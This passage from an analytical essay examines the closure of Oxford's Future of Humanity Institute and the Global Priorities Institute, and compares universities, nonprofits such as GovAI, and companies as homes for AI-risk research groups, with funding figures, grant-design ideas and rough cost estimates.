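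Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the faculty was adding new rules and procedures. Those dates are more evidence that the decisive trouble came before the email, although he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. If FHI had closed in 2019, its teams would have been intact, and it would have had more time and money to arrange their next jobs. Closing then would have looked strange from outside, because FHI had about 40 staff, a large award that was only a year old, and more attention from donors and governments than ever.

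### Warning signs for a funder

Someone deciding whether to renew FHI's funding could have learned most of the following by the end of August 2021. Open Philanthropy probably knew much of this, because FHI had asked it to approach the vice-chancellor.

| Date | Sign | Where a funder could have looked |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Relations with the faculty worsen | Separate conversations with administrators on each side |
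| 2019 | FHI's staff list administration as a threat to the institute | Conversations with staff other than the director |
| October 2019 | The offices are full | A visit |
| September 2019 to January 2021 | The committed part of the 2018 award hardly grows | The funder's own records |
| 2020 | The university can't accept money for a COVID-19 project | The project's leader |
| Late 2020 | The hiring freeze begins | The director |
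| 2021 | FHI's largest team leaves because of the faculty's restrictions | The team's leaders |
| August 2021 | Cotton-Barratt resigns and criticizes FHI's management | His letter |

Many of these signs would be weak evidence on their own. Many healthy research centers have crowded offices and staff who complain about paperwork, and nobody has counted how many of them later close. A funder who had treated every complaint in 2018 as a sign of collapse would have withdrawn from centers that went on to do well. The freeze was more serious because it prevented FHI from doing what it was funded to do. The departure of the largest team was also serious, since its leaders knew the university well and had decided they would do better without it.

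Open Philanthropy continued to fund FHI after the freeze. Its November 2021 grant for administration targeted the right problem, but more administrators could do little if the faculty was determined not to approve new posts. Before making the 2021 award for early-career programs, Open Philanthropy could have asked the faculty for a written commitment to let those programs recruit. If the faculty had refused, Open Philanthropy would have learned of the obstacle before giving the money.

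The funder should also have spoken to the faculty well before the crisis. A program officer who meets the host's head of administration every year can hear complaints while they are still about minor matters, such as SIM cards and risk assessments. The officer can also ask who at the center is responsible for the relationship and whether that person has the director's support. At FHI, Ó hÉigeartaigh had taken on this work himself, and the arrangement apparently ended after he left.

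Once a freeze begins, the funder has to act quickly. If it waits a year for the host to lift it, a center whose staff are on short contracts may already have lost a third to a half of them. Those with other offers will probably leave first, and they are the people a new host would most want to hire.

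## Choosing a home for a research group: university, independent nonprofit or company

In November 2024, seven months after FHI closed, Ough noted that a comparable institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), had survived under the same faculty. GPI also studied very large questions, in its case about how to do the most good, but Ough thought it was less eccentric than FHI and its work was easier for other academics to recognize as scholarship. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its website.

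Two institutes in one faculty had closed within sixteen months. A donor might reasonably avoid that faculty, but the closures are a much weaker reason to avoid universities in general.

### Five university centers

Cambridge has two similar centers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Sandberg describes as a sibling of FHI, opened in 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) followed in 2016. Huw Price, then a philosophy professor at Cambridge, helped found both, and both continued after he left. They began in a humanities research center that exists to house work across disciplines, and the university later grouped them in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

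| Center | Host | Leader's standing there | Size beside the host | Main funding | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, 2016 | Computer science, Berkeley | Named chair | Small group, large department | 5 years, renewed for 5 | Open in 2026 |
| CSER, 2012 | Interdisciplinary center, Cambridge | Founder held a chair | No comparable count | Several separate grants | Open in 2025 |
| CFI, 2016 | Same as CSER | Founder held a chair | No comparable count | 10 years | Open in 2025 |
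| GPI, 2018 | Philosophy, Oxford | Founder had a permanent post, her successor did not | Smaller than FHI | Repeated shorter grants | Closed July 2025 |
| FHI, 2005 | Philosophy, Oxford | Professor, but left Oxford after the closure | About 40 staff, 55 professors | 3 years | Closed April 2024 |

The founders of the three surviving centers held permanent chairs, and each center had a suitable host. CHAI's papers are ordinary computer science, and its department is used to hiring people on grants. The Cambridge centers had a host whose sole purpose was to support groups like them. CFI also started with ten years of funding, but that ends in about 2026, so its most difficult period may be just beginning.

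Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters. If two of the five centers had closed at random, the chance that they would be the two in Oxford's philosophy faculty would be one in ten. But FHI and GPI also shared a university and an office building, and the same odds apply to those features.

The overall rate of closure is nearly as uncertain. The five centers have operated for about 60 years in total, and two have closed. At that rate, a center has roughly a 70% chance of lasting ten years, but with so few closures the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 96%. As a check, if 58% of the Kellogg programs in nonprofit management were still doing similar work after 20 years, about 76% would have been after ten, assuming a steady rate. A donor should probably treat the closure of a university center as a normal risk, with perhaps a one in four chance over a decade.

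GPI's closure is in some ways more worrying than FHI's because GPI had done much of what FHI's critics recommended. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals, and its founder, Hilary Greaves, belonged to the faculty. GPI apparently kept hiring after FHI had lost permission to. Greaves's successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, had a weaker position at Oxford. She explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and had to go back in the autumn to teach. Nothing public connects the change of leader to the closure. The faculty, the funders or the researchers themselves might have decided to stop, and a donor would draw a different lesson in each case.

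GPI did useful work in its seven years. Its program for people about to start doctorates in economics placed 14 of them at universities including MIT, Stanford and Chicago, and they kept those places when the institute closed. GPI also paid philosophers to work on technical questions such as how to design an AI agent that does not resist being shut down.

### What a funder can write into a grant

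A funder has the most bargaining power before it sends any money. It could ask the host to sign a letter promising to advertise each funded post within 60 days of the director's request, and to tell the funder within a month of restricting hiring. Negotiating this might take months, and some universities will refuse to let a donor influence appointments. The letter would also be hard to enforce, since a foundation is unlikely to sue Oxford over a late job advertisement. It would be much more useful if it let the funder transfer unspent money to the team's new host after a breach.

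Paying in stages, as Open Philanthropy did with FHI's 2018 award, protects the funder's money but puts little pressure on the host. When FHI's host faculty was slow to hire, FHI lost money but the faculty lost very little.

The funder could instead pay the university's share in stages. In the earlier example of a £550,000 grant, with £50,000 for overhead and two researchers to hire, it could pay the university £25,000 when each researcher starts work. This would give the university a reason to fill the posts, but the university would have to pay for recruitment from its own funds and might appoint a weaker candidate to get the money sooner.

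### Money held outside the university

A center can also keep reserves in a separate charity. FHI had a charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, partly to support the institute. Bostrom chaired its five trustees, who all took office on 23 November 2020, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees FUTURE OF HUMANITY FOUNDATION*. The hiring freeze began around the same time. The other trustees included Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk.

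The foundation was too small to sustain a research group. It received £270,351 and spent £72,821 in the year to March 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *FUTURE OF HUMANITY FOUNDATION*. The remaining £197,530 would have employed four researchers for about six months, at the £92,000 a year each used in earlier examples. That could have kept a few good people in the field while they looked for a new home, but the foundation could not extend anyone's contract at Oxford. A separate charity also needs someone to run it, and the foundation's trustees fell 491 days behind with their official reports, and later 695 days.

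A fiscal sponsor lets a center avoid setting up its own charity. The sponsor already has a bank account, a payroll and lawyers, so it can hire a contractor or book a conference much faster than most universities can. Effective Ventures was the fiscal sponsor for FHI's $400,000 administration grant, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the sponsor for CHAI's interns.

GPI relied on this method much more heavily. Open Philanthropy gave it £2,065,000 for operating costs through Effective Ventures, followed by two more grants for the same purpose, totaling £2,395,000, through Effective Ventures and Oxford. Together the grants came to about $5.6 million, 14 times the award for FHI's administration.

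Sponsors usually charge a fee, often 5% to 10% of the money they handle. The center's staff also have two employers, two sets of rules and sometimes different pay for similar work. The main limitation is that a sponsor can do the work of a university's administrators but cannot give anyone a university post, supervise a doctorate or overrule a faculty. A sponsor can also run into trouble itself, and several groups in this field relied on the same one.

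A sponsor is most useful if the center starts using it while relations with the university are good. The university can then agree in writing who employs whom, and the center has a working payroll if it ever needs to leave. If the center turns to a sponsor only after a freeze, the faculty may, with some justification, see it as an attempt to get around the rules.

### Leaving: the Centre for the Governance of AI

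FHI's governance team is the best example of a group that left its university and did well. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gave a more specific reason at the time. DeepMind had offered the team's director, Allan Dafoe, a senior job. Oxford told him he couldn't hold both posts, and without his Oxford post the team would lose its status as an Oxford center.

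The two explanations are compatible. The team had already thought about becoming a nonprofit, partly because it expected much less administrative work. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway. The team also had good reason to be polite about Oxford in public, because several FHI staff still needed the university's permission to take part in the new organization.

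The move took several months. Garfinkel, who became acting director, wrote that the team had to arrange a fiscal sponsor, reorganize its management and build a new website. It also raised $3.8 million for the coming years. The sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose legal entity was later renamed Effective Ventures. Garfinkel thought leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programs. GovAI seems to have stayed with the sponsor for about three years, because 2025 was its first full year as an independent organization.

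GovAI grew quickly after that. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). FHI had about that many people at its peak. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in one year, which FHI could not have managed under the freeze.

The training program grew even faster. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and accepted either 74 or 81 fellows (both numbers appear in its report). About 60% of former fellows were doing longer-term work on AI governance a year after finishing. This is better evidence than anyone has published about FHI's research scholars, but it is still weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because a program that accepts fewer than one applicant in 200 will mostly choose people who would have done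 well without it.

GovAI was still expensive to run after leaving its university. In 2025 it spent $2.4 million, about 20% of its total spending, on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. CHAI's total spending was less than $2.4 million in each year from 2018 to 2021. GovAI has also had to hire its own recruiters, personnel managers and lawyer. A university provides much of this for a 10% overhead, though not always quickly.

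It's hard to say how much of GovAI's growth came from leaving Oxford. ChatGPT appeared the year after the move, and demand for people who understood AI policy rose everywhere. The Institute for Law & AI, another independent group, grew from 20 to 28 core staff in 2025 and received 9.5 times as many fellowship applications as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. GovAI is also only one successful spin-out, and failed ones get less attention. It seems safe to conclude only that Oxford's faculty would have stopped GovAI from taking advantage of much of this demand.

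After the announcement, a commenter asked how a center co-led by a DeepMind employee could do unbiased research on regulating AI companies, since regulation might lower the share price of DeepMind's owner. A member of the team replied that industry would not have a majority on the board and that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions. GovAI then published a policy on conflicts of interest, and at the time it did not accept money from private companies. Those precautions are sensible, but Oxford's refusal to allow the double appointment, which looked like obstruction to the team, also protected its credibility and would have avoided the problem altogether.

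When GovAI left Oxford, it had its own leaders, its own reputation with donors and a network that did not depend on the university. It had acquired some of these as part of FHI, and Garfinkel thanked FHI and the university for having been "an excellent initial home". A donor could plan for this from the start by funding a group at a university to give a new subject some standing, and expecting the group to leave once it has outgrown the university.

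### Staying: FHI's rescue plans

The rest of FHI stayed, and its senior staff spent the last years looking for a way to save it. Ough reports four ideas:

- Bostrom would keep control of research and hand the management to a chief executive.
- One of Oxford's colleges would take in the institute.
- The institute would move to the Faculty of Physics.
- The institute would leave the university.

A chief executive might have repaired relations with the faculty if the plan had come early enough, but would still have needed the faculty's permission to hire.

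Moving to a college or to Physics would have dealt with that problem directly. Oxford's colleges are self-governing and employ some of their own researchers, while a physics department is used to large grants and temporary staff. FHI got as far as discussing a transfer with Physics. Its staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, though nobody has published evidence of this. Physics may simply have seen little reason to take on another faculty's dispute and an institute with few physicists.

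A transfer within the university appeals to a funder because the center keeps its name, library access and visas. The move needs the agreement of the new department and, in practice, probably of the old one, which may be unwilling to help by the time the center badly needs to leave. The funder should therefore ask for a second possible host when it makes the grant.

Leaving Oxford was the only one of the four plans that had already worked for another group. FHI's staff were understandably reluctant, since they valued their association with the university and its name had brought them opportunities. But their contracts were running out while they hesitated.

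A rough calculation shows how much work a team can lose by waiting. Suppose a team on three-year contracts has five years of useful work ahead when its host freezes hiring. If it leaves at once, it loses half a year to the move and gets 4.5 years of work at full strength. If it waits a year, a third of its staff will have gone. It then either regains permission to hire and immediately refills the posts, or moves with the remaining staff and loses half a year.

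| Value of a year's work outside the university | Leave now | Wait, freeze ends | Wait, freeze continues | Chance of the freeze ending that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as inside | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 20% lower | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 42% |

If the work is just as valuable outside the university, the team should wait only when it is very confident that the freeze will end. If the university's name adds a lot, waiting for a year could be reasonable even if the freeze is slightly more likely to continue than to end. FHI's staff may have been right about the value of Oxford's name in late 2020. Still waiting in 2022 is harder to defend, because the freeze was in its second year and the governance team was already doing well outside Oxford.

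### The three homes compared

A company is the other main option, and several people from FHI and CHAI have chosen one. Companies can offer far more money. Around 2025, one company reportedly offered a single researcher about twenty times the annual budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to LawAI (2026). That budget is roughly $10 million, so the offer was worth around $200 million, enough to fund CHAI for a century at $2 million a year. Such offers are rare, but FHI could not have matched a far more ordinary one either, because its recruits had to fit Oxford's pay scales even when the institute had money to spare.

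Nonprofits set their own salaries, but they pay far less than this. About 60% of GovAI's 2025 spending went on staff, including its fellows. If each three-month fellow counts as a quarter of a full-time position, that comes to around $130,000 per position, including taxes and visas. A nonprofit can outbid a university for a good policy researcher, but both will struggle to keep a leading machine-learning engineer who cares mainly about money.

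The gap in computing power is probably harder to close. If a specialized AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, eight of them cost about $175,000 a year. At that price, CHAI's entire 2018 spending would have rented 66 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, and they control access to their unreleased models. Outside researchers can still do useful experiments with smaller models or with large ones that anyone can download. CHAI's work on the weaknesses of Go programs, for example, did not require a frontier laboratory. But researchers usually have to work inside a company to study how its newest system behaves during training.

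Companies can also move faster than anyone else when a project suits them, but they can stop just as quickly or decide not to publish the result. A tenured professor, unlike a postdoc, can criticize a company, a donor or the government without risking their salary. This is still the best argument for having some AI safety research in universities.

A nonprofit is independent of companies only if it chooses to be, and it often depends on a few donors. GovAI's main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Its researchers also advise AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its fellows go on to work for them. These connections make its advice better informed but also give skeptical politicians an easy reason to ignore it.

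Even so, governments now seem willing to trust groups without a university behind them. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the process that produced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the director of the Institute for Law & AI advised on it. The Oxford name probably helped more in getting a hearing on AI policy in 2016, because few people then had a track record in the subject.

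Some policy work may be easier outside a university. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathized with Oxford because some of FHI's publications, such as a proposal for a national institute for biological security, looked more like activism than research. Another pointed out that university social scientists often publish policy recommendations, many of them more controversial. That is true of universities as a whole, but FHI's host was a philosophy faculty, which had less reason than most to value a biosecurity proposal. Now that GovAI is outside Oxford, it no longer has to worry about whether a faculty considers its reports scholarly.

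Only universities can award doctorates, and they are still the best place to spend several years learning to do original research. Short fellowships compete well with them at getting people into jobs quickly. If one in ten of GovAI's 81 fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and we charge its whole 2025 budget to the fellowships, each changed career cost about $1.5 million. The rough estimate for CHAI's doctoral students was $1.6 million. The one-in-ten share is a guess. GovAI's budget also paid for all its research, so charging all of it to the fellowships if anything overstates their cost. A CHAI graduate has had much more training, though, and can supervise other people sooner.

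### What funders do now, and what they should do

Coefficient Giving still supports both universities and nonprofits. It funded GovAI in 2025, and by May of that year its award for interns at CHAI had roughly doubled. It does not appear to have published a general comparison of the two, so its grants are the best guide to its thinking. Its funding for GPI's operations suggests that it had become wary of relying on university administrators, though it still paid for research inside a university.

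A university also looks like better value to a donor than it is, because the cap on overhead can leave the university paying some of the center's costs. GovAI's donors have to cover such costs in full. The donor saves money as long as the university is willing to subsidize the center, which may not last in a small faculty.

If transformative AI is likely to arrive within a few years, the best argument for funding universities is the people already there. A professor with a lab, good students and a secure salary can start a new project next week. A donor can pay for a student's last year, an engineer or time on a computing cluster without asking a faculty to create a permanent institution. Universities may also be among the few places where a government could find experts who are not paid by an AI company, and it would need them most during a crisis. If the fast forecasts are wrong, the researchers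 that universities trained in the meantime will still be useful.

That argument mostly supports grants to professors and students, and gives much less support to founding a new center. A new center needs months to agree terms with its host and then months to hire, so if the fast forecasts are right, there is little chance that its first graduates would be in time. GovAI can train a new group of fellows and place them in a government office within a few months. Companies are also hiring away the senior people who could lead a new center, and much of the most urgent technical work requires models that no university can train. A donor who is confident in short timelines should find the case against founding a new center convincing.

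A donor who is less sure about timelines has good reasons to divide the work between a university and an outside nonprofit. University posts suit the professors and doctoral students, whose careers benefit most from academic standing. The nonprofit can employ the engineers, policy staff and administrators, and hold the reserves. CHAI already does a little of this with its interns. FHI and GPI also tried versions of it and still closed, but the arrangement leaves fewer people dependent on one faculty's approval.

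The host should know about the whole arrangement from the beginning and get something from it, such as paid administrators or help with teaching. The funder should also check in advance that the outside organization could employ the center's key staff within a month. If it can't, the center will have nowhere to move when its contracts start to run out.
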